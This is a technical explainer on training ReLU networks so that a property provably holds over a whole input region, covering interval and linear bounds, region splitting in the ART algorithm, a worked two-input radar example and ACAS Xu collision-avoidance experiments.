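# Training neural networks to satisfy a property over a whole input region by splitting the region

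## Properties over input regions, bounds and splitting

Neural network verification aims to prove that no input in a given region, which usually contains infinitely many, leads a trained network to a bad output. Ordinary testing only counts mistakes on a list of examples. Most verifiers start from a finished network, but some researchers use the same mathematics during training. They compute bounds on the network's possible outputs over the region, adjust the weights until those bounds meet the requirement, and split the region wherever the bounds are too loose to be useful.

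Much of this work concerns ReLU networks, which pass a vector through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the vector by a weight matrix W and adds a vector b. Every layer except the last then replaces negative entries with zero, using the rectified linear unit (ReLU), ReLU(t) = max(t, 0). Each entry of these vectors is the value of one neuron. A classifier outputs one score per class and predicts the class with the highest score.

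### Properties, and why samples cannot prove them

*ART* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) defines a property as an input box paired with an output condition. The box sets a lower and an upper limit for each input, and the condition combines linear inequalities on the outputs using "and", "or" and "not". A network satisfies the property if every input in the box gives an output that meets the condition. One example comes from ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision avoidance system whose networks recommend turns. If an intruder is far away and much slower than one's own aircraft, the network should advise "clear of conflict", whatever the directions of the two aircraft. At least one well-trained network in the system violates this property.

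The annual competition for verifiers uses the same form but calls the two parts the pre-condition and post-condition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the competition's files describe a violation of the property. A tool therefore proves the property by showing that no input fits that description.

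The condition on the outputs can be written as a single number that must be positive. If the property is that output y₁ exceeds output y₂, let F(x) = y₁ − y₂. The property holds when F(x) > 0 for every x in the box. The margin is the smallest value of F over the box, which is the amount by which the network's true outputs satisfy the property.

Much of the literature proves a narrower property, local robustness, which requires that all inputs very similar to a given input receive the same class (Anderson, Pailoor and colleagues, 2019, *Optimization and Abstraction*). For handwritten digits, *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) lets every pixel move by up to 0.1 or 0.3 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. Each proof covers a small ball around one image, so every image needs its own proof. A global property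 covers a large and meaningful part of the input domain, such as every intruder speed between 0 and 500 miles per hour (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018, *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals*). Bounds loosen as the region grows, and Lin and colleagues argue that the approximation error of local robustness methods becomes non-negligible for global properties.

Searching a region for violations can refute a property but cannot prove it, because the search tests only finitely many of the region's infinitely many inputs. Even a determined search can miss a violation, as Gowal and colleagues show with an image of an eight. They ran a gradient attack, which repeatedly nudges the pixels in the direction most likely to cause a mistake. After 200 steps and ten random restarts, the network still classified the worst image found as an eight. An exhaustive search within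 the same limits found an image that the network classified as a two.

### Enclosing every output

A verifier can cover infinitely many inputs at once by passing a set through the network instead of a single point. The exact set of outputs has a complicated shape, so verifiers enclose it in a simpler shape from a fixed family, called the abstract domain. The simplest family is boxes, which give each neuron a lower and an upper bound, computed layer by layer. These are called interval bounds.

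Two rules are enough to bound the outputs of a ReLU network. For a linear layer, if the incoming box has centre μ and radius r (half its width in each coordinate), the outgoing box has centre Wμ + b and radius |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of W's entries. ReLU never decreases, so its output bounds come from applying max(·, 0) to the lower and upper input bounds separately. Gowal and colleagues estimate that this takes about as much computation as two ordinary passes through the network. They also merge the final comparison, y₁ − y₂ in the example above, into the last weight matrix before computing bounds, which gives a tighter result than bounding each output and then subtracting.

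Interval arithmetic ignores whether values depend on the same input, so its bounds can be wider than necessary. Wang and colleagues illustrate this "dependency problem" with two neurons that compute 2x and −x for x between 0 and 1. Their sum is x, so it lies in [0, 1], but adding the intervals [0, 2] and [−1, 0] gives [−1, 2].

Linear bounds are linear functions of the input x that lie below and above the output over the whole box. CROWN and DeepPoly are two well-known methods for computing them. Linear layers introduce no error, but ReLUs do. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on one of the leading verifiers, describes the standard way to handle them. Suppose the value t entering a ReLU lies between ℓ and u.

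- If u ≤ 0, the output is exactly 0.
- If ℓ ≥ 0, the output is exactly t.
- If ℓ < 0 < u, the upper bound is the straight line u(t − ℓ)/(u − ℓ), which joins the two ends of the bent curve, and the lower bound is αt for any α between 0 and 1.

The verifier then works backwards, starting with F as a linear function of the last hidden layer. To get a lower bound on F, it replaces each ReLU by its lower line where the coefficient is positive and by its upper line where the coefficient is negative. It then substitutes the preceding linear layer and repeats until only the input is left, which gives F(x) ≥ a·x + c everywhere in the box. The right-hand side is smallest when every input with a positive coefficient is at its lower limit and every other input is at its upper limit. The method also needs ℓ and u for every neuron, and the tightest simple way to get them is to run the same procedure on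 the earlier layers. According to Li and colleagues, one backward run takes about as much computation as a gradient and gives much tighter bounds than intervals do.

The error of the upper line is largest at t = 0, where it equals u|ℓ|/(u + |ℓ|), which is at most a quarter of the width u − ℓ. Halving a neuron's range therefore halves the worst possible error of its upper line, and the error disappears if the shorter range no longer contains zero. This is the main reason splitting the input region helps.

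Interval bounds and linear bounds are both sound, meaning that a method that relies on them never declares a false property proved. They are not complete, because the computed range may include outputs that the network never produces, which can leave a true property unproved. The bound gap is the difference between the computed worst case and the true worst case. The property is proved on a region exactly when the margin there is larger than the bound gap. Training can widen the margin and can also change the weights in ways that shrink the gap. For a network with fixed weights, the only remedies are tighter bounds and smaller regions.

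Researchers take soundness seriously. In Ladner and colleagues' competition, a correct answer earns 10 points, a timeout earns none, and a wrong answer loses 150. But Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, point out that the usual guarantee applies to the network in exact arithmetic, whereas a deployed network runs in floating point, with rounding that depends on the precision and order of the operations. They built networks that detect such features of their environment and used them to mislead every verifier they tested. A proof about the network as a mathematical function therefore may not hold for the running program, and by their account verifying the running program is computationally harder.

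### Splitting the region

When a box is too large for its bounds to prove the property, a verifier can cut it in two and bound each half. Repeating this is called branch-and-bound, and the resulting boxes are called the pieces of the region. Splitting a piece is called refinement, and the refinement depth of a piece is the number of bisections it took to get from the original region to that piece.

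The verifier that Li and colleagues describe first runs a gradient attack on the whole region, because a counterexample would disprove the property immediately. If the attack fails, the verifier computes linear bounds once without splitting. If those bounds do not prove the property, it puts the region on a stack, then repeatedly takes a batch of pieces off the stack, bounds them in parallel, discards those on which F is provably positive, and bisects the rest. It also attacks the individual pieces, where violations may be easier to find. If the stack empties, the property holds. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of pieces at a time, but the verifier returns "inconclusive" if it exhausts its budget.

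The choice of where to cut matters a lot. The simplest rule is to bisect the longest edge of the box. Li and colleagues usually prefer to cut the input i with the largest |aᵢ|(uᵢ − ℓᵢ), where a·x + c is the linear bound that the verifier has just computed and ℓᵢ and uᵢ are here the limits of input i. The bound varies most along this input. They note that this rule does not always do better than bisecting the longest edge.

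The same loop handles properties that combine several inequalities. If they are joined by "and", the verifier must certify every inequality on every piece. If they are joined by "or", it needs to certify only one inequality on each piece, which can differ between pieces. A few splits may therefore make an "or" property provable even when no single inequality holds over the whole region.

Wang and colleagues prove that repeated splitting converges for interval bounds. On any network with finitely many layers, the width of the computed output range is at most a constant times the width of the input box, so enough bisections make the range as precise as desired. Any property that holds with a positive margin can therefore be proved in principle. But bisecting every piece to depth k leaves 2ᵏ pieces, and the count can grow exponentially with the number of input dimensions, as *Efficient Neural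 Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) points out.

For that reason, verifiers of image classifiers usually split on neurons instead. They consider separately the case where a neuron's incoming value is non-negative, so its ReLU passes the value on unchanged, and the case where it is negative, so the ReLU outputs zero. Once every neuron is decided, the network reduces to a single linear map. A network with N ReLUs has up to 2ᴺ such combinations, according to *Learning to Split* (2025), but the bounds often fix a neuron's sign in advance, so it needs no split. Some tools use both approaches. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists PyRAT, which splits inputs on smaller problems and neurons on larger ReLU networks, and CORA, which splits both at once. Splitting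 the input region has a further advantage for training, because a box of inputs stays the same when the weights change, while the set of inputs on which a given neuron is positive shifts with every update.

Another approach is to simplify the network instead of splitting the region. Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz (2019), in *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification*, merge neurons within a layer so that the smaller network's output is never below the original's. If the smaller network's output stays under a required ceiling, so does the original's. If the verifier finds a counterexample that the original network does not share, they split a merged neuron back into two and try again. In their paper, "refinement" means enlarging the network rather than dividing the region into smaller boxes.

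### Where the combination came from

Elboher and colleagues use a loop called counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, which comes from model checking, the automatic verification of hardware and software. The loop checks a coarser model in place of the system. This model permits everything the system can do and perhaps more, so if the model is safe, the system is too. If the model yields a counterexample that the system cannot produce, the loop refines the model just enough to exclude it.

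ReluVal, the verifier that Wang and colleagues built in 2018, applied a similar idea to neural network inputs. It combined bisection with "symbolic intervals", an early form of linear bounds, and ran on average 200 times faster than Reluplex, a verifier built around a specialised constraint solver. Within four hours, it proved a property on which Reluplex had timed out after more than five days. Charon, which Anderson and colleagues published the following year, alternated between searching for a counterexample and attempting a proof, and split the region when both failed. It learned where to split and which abstract domain to use from a set of training problems. Charon solved 2.6 times as many benchmarks as ReluVal, but neither tool changed the network it verified.

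Certified training developed alongside them. It minimises a computed bound on the worst violation, whereas ordinary training minimises the error at sampled points. Gradient descent can minimise this bound because it is differentiable in the weights almost everywhere. In 2018, Mirman, Gehr and Vechev introduced DiffAI, which propagates geometric shapes through the network during training. Gowal and colleagues used plain interval bounds the same year. For each image, they computed the classification loss with the true class's score at its lower bound and every other class's score at its upper bound, then added this worst-case loss to the ordinary loss. To keep training stable, they had to start with a perturbation size of zero and increase it slowly.

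Surprisingly, training against interval bounds produced networks on which the bounds were tight, although they are loose on an arbitrary network. On the MNIST digits with perturbations of 0.1, the share of test images without a proof of correct classification fell from 3.67%, the previous best, to 2.23%. However, the input regions were all balls around data points and did not need to be split.

Lin and colleagues combined the two lines of work in 2020 by splitting the region during training. Their correctness loss is the worst violation that the computed bounds allow, and the property is proved if this loss reaches zero on every piece. ReluVal and Charon are now outdated. The verifier α,β-CROWN won the 2025 and 2026 competitions, and its developers also train on pieces of the region. In Li and colleagues' scheme, the training set contains boxes that together fill the region. The loss is the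 amount by which a box's certified lower bound falls below zero, averaged over all the boxes. If gradient descent fails to push a box's bound above zero, they replace the box with its two halves.

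## A two-input example worked by hand

Lin and colleagues explain their training algorithm, ART, with a toy radar monitor for a car. The radar tracks one object and measures its normalised relative speed v, which is positive if the object is getting closer, and its direction θ in radians. A tiny network turns these into two scores, y₁ for "report" and y₂ for "ignore", and the monitor takes the action with the higher score. The monitor must report every object in front of the car that is approaching or keeping its distance, so the property requires y₁ > y₂ everywhere in the box where v is in [0, 5] and θ is in [0.5, 2.5].

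The initial network has two hidden neurons and no biases:

- p₁ = v + 0.5θ and p₂ = v − θ
- q₁ = max(p₁, 0) and q₂ = max(p₂, 0)
- y₁ = q₁ − q₂ and y₂ = 0.5q₁ + q₂

At v = 4 and θ = 1, the hidden neurons have values 4.5 and 3, so y₁ = 1.5 and y₂ = 5.25, and the monitor ignores an approaching object. The property is therefore false for these weights. The task is to find weights that make it both true and provable.

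### The computed violation and the real one

Interval bounds put p₁ in [0.25, 6.25] and p₂ in [−2.5, 4.5]. The ReLU leaves the first interval unchanged and raises the lower end of the second to 0. The lower bound on y₁ uses the smallest q₁ and the largest q₂, giving 0.25 − 4.5 = −4.25, and the upper bound is 6.25 − 0 = 6.25. The same method puts y₂ in [0.125, 7.625].

Let V = y₂ − y₁ be the violation at an input, so that the property requires V < 0 everywhere in the box. Subtracting the two output intervals gives a worst case of 7.625 + 4.25 = 11.875. (Measured as a straight-line distance in the plane of y₁ and y₂, it would be 11.875/√2, or about 8.40. The constant factor makes no difference to the argument.)

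Lin and colleagues do not calculate how much of the 11.875 is true violation, but their network is small enough to work this out by hand. The true violations, gap formula and training steps below are not in their paper; they come from applying ordinary algebra to their network.

Since p₁ is positive throughout the box, V = 2q₂ − 0.5q₁ simplifies to 1.5v − 2.25θ when v ≥ θ, and to −0.5v − 0.25θ when v < θ. The second expression is always negative on the box. The first is positive when v > 1.5θ, which holds on 55% of the box. V reaches its maximum of 6.375 at the highest speed and smallest angle, v = 5 and θ = 0.5. The bound exceeds this maximum by 5.5.

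The whole gap comes from q₁. The upper bound on y₂ uses q₁ = 6.25 and the lower bound on y₁ uses q₁ = 0.25, although no single object can produce both values. This is the dependency problem again, and smaller boxes reduce it because q₁ varies less within them. Halving both input ranges gives four smaller boxes. The computed values in this table are from the paper, and this report adds the other two columns.

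| Speed v | Angle θ | Computed worst violation | True worst violation | Bound gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 to 5 | 0.5 to 1.5 | 9.125 | 6.375 | 2.75 |
| 2.5 to 5 | 1.5 to 2.5 | 6.875 | 4.125 | 2.75 |
| 0 to 2.5 | 0.5 to 1.5 | 5.375 | 2.625 | 2.75 |
| 0 to 2.5 | 1.5 to 2.5 | 3.125 | 0.375 | 2.75 |

The gap has halved on every piece, but the largest true violation is still 6.375. However finely one splits the box, some piece will contain the point v = 5, θ = 0.5, and no sound bound on that piece can be below 6.375. Removing the violation requires changing the network's weights, because splitting only removes the gap.

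Splitting does prove the property on parts of the box where it already holds. For example, when v is between 0 and 0.5 and θ is between 2 and 2.5, the true worst violation is −0.5, so the margin is 0.5. The gap of 0.375 raises the computed worst case to −0.125, which is still negative and so proves the property there. No such proof is possible on the four large pieces, because each contains objects that the monitor wrongly ignores.

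### Which input to split

The gap has a simple formula. Consider a piece on which v runs from v₋ to v₊ and θ runs from θ₋ to θ₊, with v₊ ≥ θ₋. Interval bounds give a worst violation of

2(v₊ − θ₋) + 0.5(v₊ + 0.5θ₊) − (v₋ + 0.5θ₋).

The true violation at the corner (v₊, θ₋) is

2(v₊ − θ₋) − 0.5(v₊ + 0.5θ₋).

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves (v₊ − v₋) + (θ₊ − θ₋)/4. The true worst violation on the piece is at least as large as the violation at this corner, so:

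**bound gap ≤ (width in v) + (width in θ)/4**

If v₊ < θ₋, q₂ is zero on the whole piece and the gap is even smaller, equal to half the width in v plus a quarter of the width in θ. The formula gives 5 + 0.5 = 5.5 for the original box and 2.5 + 0.25 = 2.75 for each of the four pieces.

Speed therefore accounts for ten elevenths of the original gap. Halving only the speed range lowers the worst computed violation from 11.875 to 9.375, as Lin and colleagues report. Halving only the angle range would lower it to 11.625. The four-way split reached 9.125, so halving the angle range as well as the speed range doubles the number of pieces but lowers the violation by only another 0.25. The extra pieces are harmless with two inputs, but halving all d inputs produces 2ᵈ pieces at each step, so ART cuts one input at a time.

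A tighter bound can make splitting unnecessary. Merging the comparison y₂ − y₁ into the last layer before bounding it, as Gowal and colleagues do, lowers the worst computed violation to 2 × 4.5 − 0.5 × 0.25 = 8.875, which is below the interval result on four pieces without merging.

Linear bounds leave no gap at all. They treat q₁ exactly because p₁ is always positive. For q₂, the upper line is (4.5/7)(p₂ + 2.5), and substituting it into V gives

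V ≤ (9/7)(v − θ + 2.5) − 0.5v − 0.25θ.

The right-hand side is largest at v = 5, θ = 0.5, where it equals 6.375, the true worst case. This match is partly luck, because p₂ reaches its maximum at the same corner, where the upper line touches the ReLU. If the worst point were in the middle of p₂'s range, the line would lie above the ReLU there and the bound would exceed the true worst case.

Wang and colleagues give a similar example for ReluVal. Plain intervals put the output of their small network in [0, 22], and one bisection narrows this to [2, 20], but symbolic intervals give the exact range, [6, 16], without splitting. Tighter bounds and deeper splitting are thus partly interchangeable, but how much splitting a tighter bound saves depends on the network, whose weights change throughout training.

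### What splitting does to a training step

Verifiers split the input region to finish a proof. ART also splits it because a loose bound gives gradient descent the wrong directions, and the radar network shows how this happens.

The weight that connects v to p₁ is initially 1. At the true worst point, raising this weight by a small amount raises q₁ by five times as much. Each unit of q₁ adds 1 to y₁ and 0.5 to y₂, so the violation falls at a rate of 2.5, and training should increase the weight. But the interval bound for the whole box combines the largest q₁, where v = 5, with the smallest, where v = 0. Raising the weight increases the largest q₁ but not the smallest, so the computed violation rises at a rate of 2.5 and its gradient has the wrong sign.

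On the worst of the four pieces, where v starts at 2.5, the two effects cancel, so the gradient is zero. Halving the speed range again, so that v runs from 3.75 to 5, makes the computed violation fall at a rate of 1.25 as the weight rises. This rate approaches the true value as the pieces shrink.

Most of the other weights have gradients of the correct sign even without splitting, so training on the loose bound still makes progress. Suppose we take one step of plain gradient descent on all eight weights, with a learning rate of 0.01:

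| Bound used for the step | True worst violation afterwards |
|---|---|
| Intervals on the whole box | 4.74 |
| Intervals on the worst of four pieces | 4.56 |
| Exact worst case | 4.38 |

All three steps start from a true violation of 6.375. The step on the whole box also lowers the computed violation from 11.875 to 10.06, but the gap between the two only falls from 5.5 to 5.32, so almost all of the improvement is in the true violation. Later in training, when the true violation is close to zero or negative, the gap makes up most of the loss, so using finer pieces matters more.

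### The ART algorithm

ART takes a network, a labelled training set and one or more properties, each with its own input box. It uses two versions of the correctness loss.

The concrete loss of a single output vector is its distance to the nearest vector that satisfies the condition, so it is zero if the condition holds. When a condition combines several inequalities, ART takes the maximum of their losses for "and" and the minimum for "or". For example, if an output misses one inequality by 2 and another by 5, the loss is 5 if both must hold and 2 if only one must. The maximum can be smaller than the true distance to the set where both inequalities hold, but it is zero for the same outputs, and the proof uses only that property.

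The abstract loss is the largest concrete loss that the computed bounds allow on a piece. For common abstract domains, this maximum occurs at a corner of the output box, so checking the corners is enough. Lin and colleagues implement the condition as extra linear and max-pooling layers at the end of the network, so standard software can differentiate the loss with respect to the weights.

Each iteration runs as follows.

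1. Compute bounds and the abstract correctness loss on every piece. Compute the ordinary accuracy loss, such as cross-entropy, on the labelled data.
2. If the correctness loss is zero on every piece and the accuracy is acceptable, stop and return the network.
3. Add the correctness loss to the accuracy loss, compute the gradient of the sum with respect to the weights, and update the weights.
4. Select the k pieces with the largest correctness losses.
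5. On each selected piece, give every input a score: the size of the loss's gradient with respect to that input, multiplied by the width of the piece along it.
6. Bisect each selected piece along the input with the highest score, put the two halves in its place, and return to step 1.

In the 2019 draft of the paper, the rule for step 4 was instead to split every piece whose loss was at least the average, weighted by size. In the radar example the average over the four pieces is 6.125, so this rule would split both high-speed pieces, while the later rule with k = 1 would split only the worst. A fixed k limits growth to at most k new pieces per iteration. Lin and colleagues also allow splitting to begin before the first weight update, so that the network doesn't train on the loosest bounds.

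The score in step 5 adapts a rule from ReluVal. Using the gradient of V at the worst corner, speed scores 1.5 × 5 = 7.5 and angle scores 2.25 × 2 = 4.5, so ART would cut speed, the same choice the gap formula gives. After that cut, the speed score drops to 3.75 and ART would cut the angle next, although speed still contributes 2.5 to the gap and the angle only 0.5. The score measures how much the violation varies across a piece, which is related to, but different from, how loose the bounds are. A poor choice creates extra pieces but cannot lead to a false proof.

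The accuracy loss is needed because a useless monitor that reports everything would satisfy the property perfectly. Chung and Kousik (2025), in *Provably-Safe Neural Network Training Using Hybrid Zonotope Reachability Analysis*, describe the general version of this, which sets the last layer's weights to zero and chooses a constant output outside the unsafe region. Adding the two losses discourages such solutions but does not exclude them, so the accuracy of the final network still needs a separate check.

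On the radar example, Lin and colleagues report that the loss reached zero after 11 iterations, with the box split into 76 pieces. Their 2019 draft reported 16 iterations and 123 pieces, at a learning rate of 0.01. Bisecting every piece 11 times would have produced 2,048 pieces, so bisecting only the worst ones saved a lot of work. Still, producing 76 pieces takes at least seven levels of bisection, which is a lot for a network with two inputs and four hidden and output neurons.

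One likely reason is that the correctness loss is flat once it reaches zero. It then provides no gradient to widen a margin beyond what the current pieces require, so training can stop at a network that is only just provable. A stricter training target would probably allow larger pieces but make the network somewhat less accurate.

### What a loss of zero proves

If ART returns a network with zero correctness loss, the soundness theorem guarantees that the network satisfies every given property. The theorem requires a sound abstract domain and a version of every network layer that operates on that domain. It holds because sound bounds enclose every actual output on a piece, so zero loss means that all those outputs satisfy the condition, and the pieces together cover the original box.

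This argument holds however ART chose the pieces and the weights, even if splitting does not tighten the bounds. Wang and colleagues prove that, with intervals, a smaller box never gives a wider output range. The 2019 draft included a similar theorem for the correctness loss over abstract domains in general, but that result can fail for linear bounds. According to the PyPI page for *DiffAbs*, a library of differentiable abstract domains by ART's first author, a smaller piece sometimes had a larger computed violation under DeepPoly than the piece containing it.

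A refinement step can make the loss go up because of how DeepPoly bounds each undecided ReLU from below. It uses either 0 or the ReLU's incoming value t as the lower line, whichever encloses less area. If t lies in [−2, 1.9], DeepPoly picks 0, and the lower bound on the ReLU's output is 0. If a split shrinks the range to [−1.8, 1.9], it switches to t, and the lower bound drops to −1.8. The bounds are sound either way, so the theorem still holds. The library avoids the problem by always choosing 0.

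The larger limitation is that nothing guarantees the loss will reach zero. Wang and colleagues' convergence result covers only fixed weights that already satisfy the property with a positive margin. ART keeps changing the weights, and gradient descent may never find ones that satisfy the property in this way. Reducing the accuracy loss can also move the weights away from satisfying the property, especially if some training labels contradict it.

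In some cases no suitable network exists. The radar network has no biases, so both its outputs are zero at v = 0, θ = 0, whatever its weights are. If the property's box included that point, no amount of training or splitting could make y₁ > y₂ there. ART cannot distinguish an impossible property from one that needs more time.

The theorem also applies only when the correctness loss is exactly zero, but the pseudocode in the 2019 draft lets training stop at a small positive threshold. A network whose loss is still positive may be very nearly correct, or it may be entirely correct with slightly loose bounds.

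A subtler problem is that the loss can be zero when the outputs tie. The published example requires y₁ > y₂, but an output with y₁ = y₂ is at distance zero from the set where y₁ > y₂, because outputs that satisfy the condition lie arbitrarily close to it. If all four output weights of the radar network are zero, every input gives y₁ = y₂ = 0, so the loss is zero on the whole box without any splitting, even though the strict property is false everywhere. The theorem is correct for conditions such as y₁ ≥ y₂, which the 2019 draft used. For a strict inequality, the simplest repair is to train for y₁ ≥ y₂ + δ with a small positive δ.

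Chung and Kousik avoid ties with a strict stopping test. They compute the exact set of outputs for a ReLU network and find the factor r by which the input set would have to shrink or grow for its outputs to just touch the unsafe region. The network is safe only if r > 1, so it fails if its outputs touch the unsafe region at r = 1. They train on the loss 1 − r and stop when it is negative.

Their output sets are exact, so they also have no bound gap and no need to split. They object that methods based on over-approximation limit which solutions training can find, since a safe network with loose bounds still looks unsafe. That criticism is fair for training on a fixed box, but refinement weakens it, because smaller pieces let ART accept networks it would have rejected earlier. Exactness also takes a lot of computation. Their safety check is a mixed-integer program, an NP-complete type of problem,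 with a binary variable for every hidden neuron, and they demonstrate the method on networks with up to 240 neurons.

Finally, the theorem assumes exact arithmetic, while ART computes its bounds in PyTorch with ordinary floating-point numbers. Talbot warns in *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification* that rounding errors can accumulate during bound computations and make a verifier's answer unsound. The computed worst violation could be exactly zero when the true one is slightly positive. Rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up would fix this, and so would a δ larger than the accumulated error. Neither fix addresses the mismatch that Szász and colleagues exploited between the proved network and the deployed one.

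## Collision avoidance for aircraft and cars

Lin and colleagues tested ART on two collision avoidance tasks. The larger test used ACAS Xu, which advises unmanned aircraft how to turn when another aircraft, the intruder, comes near. It gives one of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left or strong right.

The original controller looks up its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which is too large for older aircraft computers. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) describes replacing the table with 45 neural networks that approximate it and take up about 3 megabytes. According to *Using Quantifier Elimination to Enhance the Safety Assurance of Deep Neural Networks* (2019), each network handles one combination of the previous advisory (five options) and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values).

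All 45 networks have six hidden layers of 50 ReLU neurons and take five inputs:

- the distance to the intruder, in feet
- the angle to the intruder, relative to the aircraft's own heading
- the intruder's heading, relative to the aircraft's own heading
- the aircraft's own speed, in feet per second
- the intruder's speed, in feet per second

They output one score per advisory, and the system gives the advisory with the lowest score.

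### What the properties require

The paper that introduced Reluplex set out ten properties for these networks. Bauer-Marquart, Boetius and colleagues (2021), in *SpecRepair*, give the exact input box for property 2, and Leino, Fromherz and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification*, give it for property 3:

| | Property 2 | Property 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | at least 55,947.691 | 1,500 to 1,800 |
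| Angle to intruder (radians) | any | −0.06 to 0.06 |
| Intruder's heading (radians) | any | at least 3.10 |
| Own speed | at least 1,145 | at least 980 |
| Intruder's speed | at most 60 | at least 960 |
| Requirement | "clear of conflict" does not have the highest score | "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score |

The network advises the action with the lowest score. Property 2 covers a distant, slow intruder and requires only that "clear of conflict" not have the highest score. This is much weaker than saying the network should advise "clear of conflict", which is how people often summarise the property. Property 3 covers a close intruder flying almost straight at the aircraft. It says the network must not advise "clear of conflict", but doesn't specify which turn to advise. Leino and colleagues point out that many expert specifications are like this, so the network still has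 to learn the right action from data.

Both boxes are a tiny part of the input space. The networks accept distances up to 60,760 feet, own speeds from 100 to 1,200 and intruder speeds from 0 to 1,200. Property 2 therefore covers about 0.02% of the space, and property 3 about one part in 40 million. In a uniform sample of 10,000 points, about two would fall in the first box and almost certainly none in the second. Both properties are still global, because each covers every encounter of a certain kind.

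The ten properties concern single pieces of advice, so satisfying them does not guarantee that two aircraft will stay apart over a whole encounter. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* noted in 2020 that nobody had proved such separation for the 45 networks.

### How ART trained the networks

The original training data are not public, so Lin and colleagues sampled 10,000 training points and 5,000 test points uniformly from the input space and labelled them with the original network's advice. "Accuracy" in their results therefore means agreement with the original network, whose advice is not always correct.

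They started from the original weights where available and computed bounds with DeepPoly. Before the first weight update, they split the property boxes into as many as 5,000 pieces. They then split up to 200 of the worst pieces per epoch, for at most 100 epochs.

That allows up to 25,000 pieces. If four properties shared them equally, each would have about 6,250, which takes fewer than 13 levels of bisection, or roughly two and a half cuts for each of the five inputs. ART splits unevenly, but the typical refinement depth is modest.

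Earlier verification had found violations in 36 of the 45 networks and none in the other nine. Lin and colleagues used the unsafe networks to test whether ART could make a network safe. They used the safe ones to measure any loss of accuracy, because an unsafe network's labels may be unsafe.

| Networks | Splitting | Share certified | Lowest accuracy | Mean accuracy | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
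| 36 unsafe | yes | 100% | 90.38% | 96.10% | 98.70% |
| 36 unsafe | no | 94.44% | 87.88% | 94.45% | 98.22% |
| 9 safe | yes | 100% | 93.82% | 96.25% | 99.92% |
| 9 safe | no | 88.89% | 86.32% | 94.29% | 99.92% |

Training took 69 seconds per network on average with splitting and 58 seconds without.

### How much splitting helped

The difference is smaller than it looks in percentages. For 34 of the 36 networks (94.44%) and eight of the other nine (88.89%), gradient descent found weights for which DeepPoly could prove every property without any splitting. Splitting therefore made the difference for only three of the 45 networks.

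Splitting raised mean accuracy by 1.65 points on the unsafe networks and 1.96 points on the safe ones, and it raised the lowest accuracy among the safe networks by 7.5 points. These gains would be expected if making a network's margin larger than the bound gap requires losing some agreement with the training labels.

Before retraining, a network with the original weights agrees perfectly with the labels, because those weights produced them. ART's mean accuracy of 96.25% on the nine safe networks is therefore a drop of 3.75 points, although a verifier had already shown that these networks satisfied their properties. Most of the property boxes contain almost no test points, so most of the drop must come from changed advice in encounters that the properties don't cover. Some of it may come from retraining on only 10,000 points. A run without the correctness loss would show how much, but Lin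 and colleagues do not report one.

The 2019 draft of their paper warned that many ACAS Xu networks advise "clear of conflict" for most inputs, so a network that always did so could appear both safe and accurate. They balanced the training data between the advisories for the draft. The 2020 paper describes uniform sampling and doesn't mention balancing, so its reported accuracies may be misleadingly high.

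The draft gives better evidence that splitting can be essential. It covers eight networks, chosen to include every combination of properties found among the 45 networks. On these eight, ART split up to 100 pieces of the input region per epoch.

| Properties required | Final number of pieces | Epochs with splitting | Epochs without splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 3, 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
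| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 13 | 4 | 12 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 8 | 41 | 6 | 10 |
| 1, 7 | 87 | 6 | 10 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 9 | 170 | 8 | 8 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 10 | 494 | 18 | not certified after 2,000 |
| 1, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 2,836 | 34 | not certified after 2,000 |

The hardest network took 54 seconds on an ordinary laptop, and none of the others took more than 5 seconds.

The number of pieces closely follows the type of requirement, and the three networks that had to give a specific advisory needed the most. Properties 5, 6, 9 and 10 each require one specific advisory. For example, property 10 requires "clear of conflict" for a distant intruder. The required advisory's score must be lower than each of the other four, so the bounds must prove four inequalities on every piece. Properties 2, 3 and 4 only exclude one ranking of "clear of conflict", so proving one inequality out of four is enough on each piece.

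The Reluplex paper applies each of properties 5 to 10 to a single network. Most of the 45 networks only have to satisfy some of the first four properties, which are easy. An average over all 45 therefore mostly measures performance on easy properties, which probably explains why splitting made so little difference in the 2020 results.

Even 2,836 pieces is not a very deep split. Divided equally among five properties, it is about 567 pieces each, which takes just over nine levels of bisection, or fewer than two cuts per input on average.

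The draft also compared different numbers of initial pieces. With no splitting, accuracy was often much lower than in ordinary training and fluctuated between epochs. It improved with 100, 1,000 and 5,000 initial pieces, and with 5,000 it was often higher than in ordinary training. Lin and colleagues attribute this to training on safety and accuracy together. A simpler possibility is that the ordinary networks had a lot of room for improvement, since three of the eight reached only 69% to 76% accuracy.

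### Training on counterexamples instead

Another approach is to find inputs that violate the property, add them to the training data, retrain and check again. This needs no bounds during training. Lin and colleagues tried it on eight networks, using ReluVal to find the counterexamples, and stopped after 20 epochs because they saw no improvement. In a second run, they trained on 5,000 points sampled from the property boxes. Both methods failed to enforce the properties in most cases, and some networks lost a lot of accuracy. Lin and colleagues concluded that it is difficult to produce safe networks by training on counterexamples.

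The 2019 draft describes an earlier version of this experiment in more detail, and that version was a weak test. The network had to satisfy four properties, and ReluVal supplied at most one counterexample per property in each epoch. After ten epochs, there were at most 40 counterexamples and 10,000 ordinary training points. The network also started giving the same advisory for every input after one epoch. Four extra data points should not cause this in a well-tuned training run, so the loss function or the learning rate was probably at fault.

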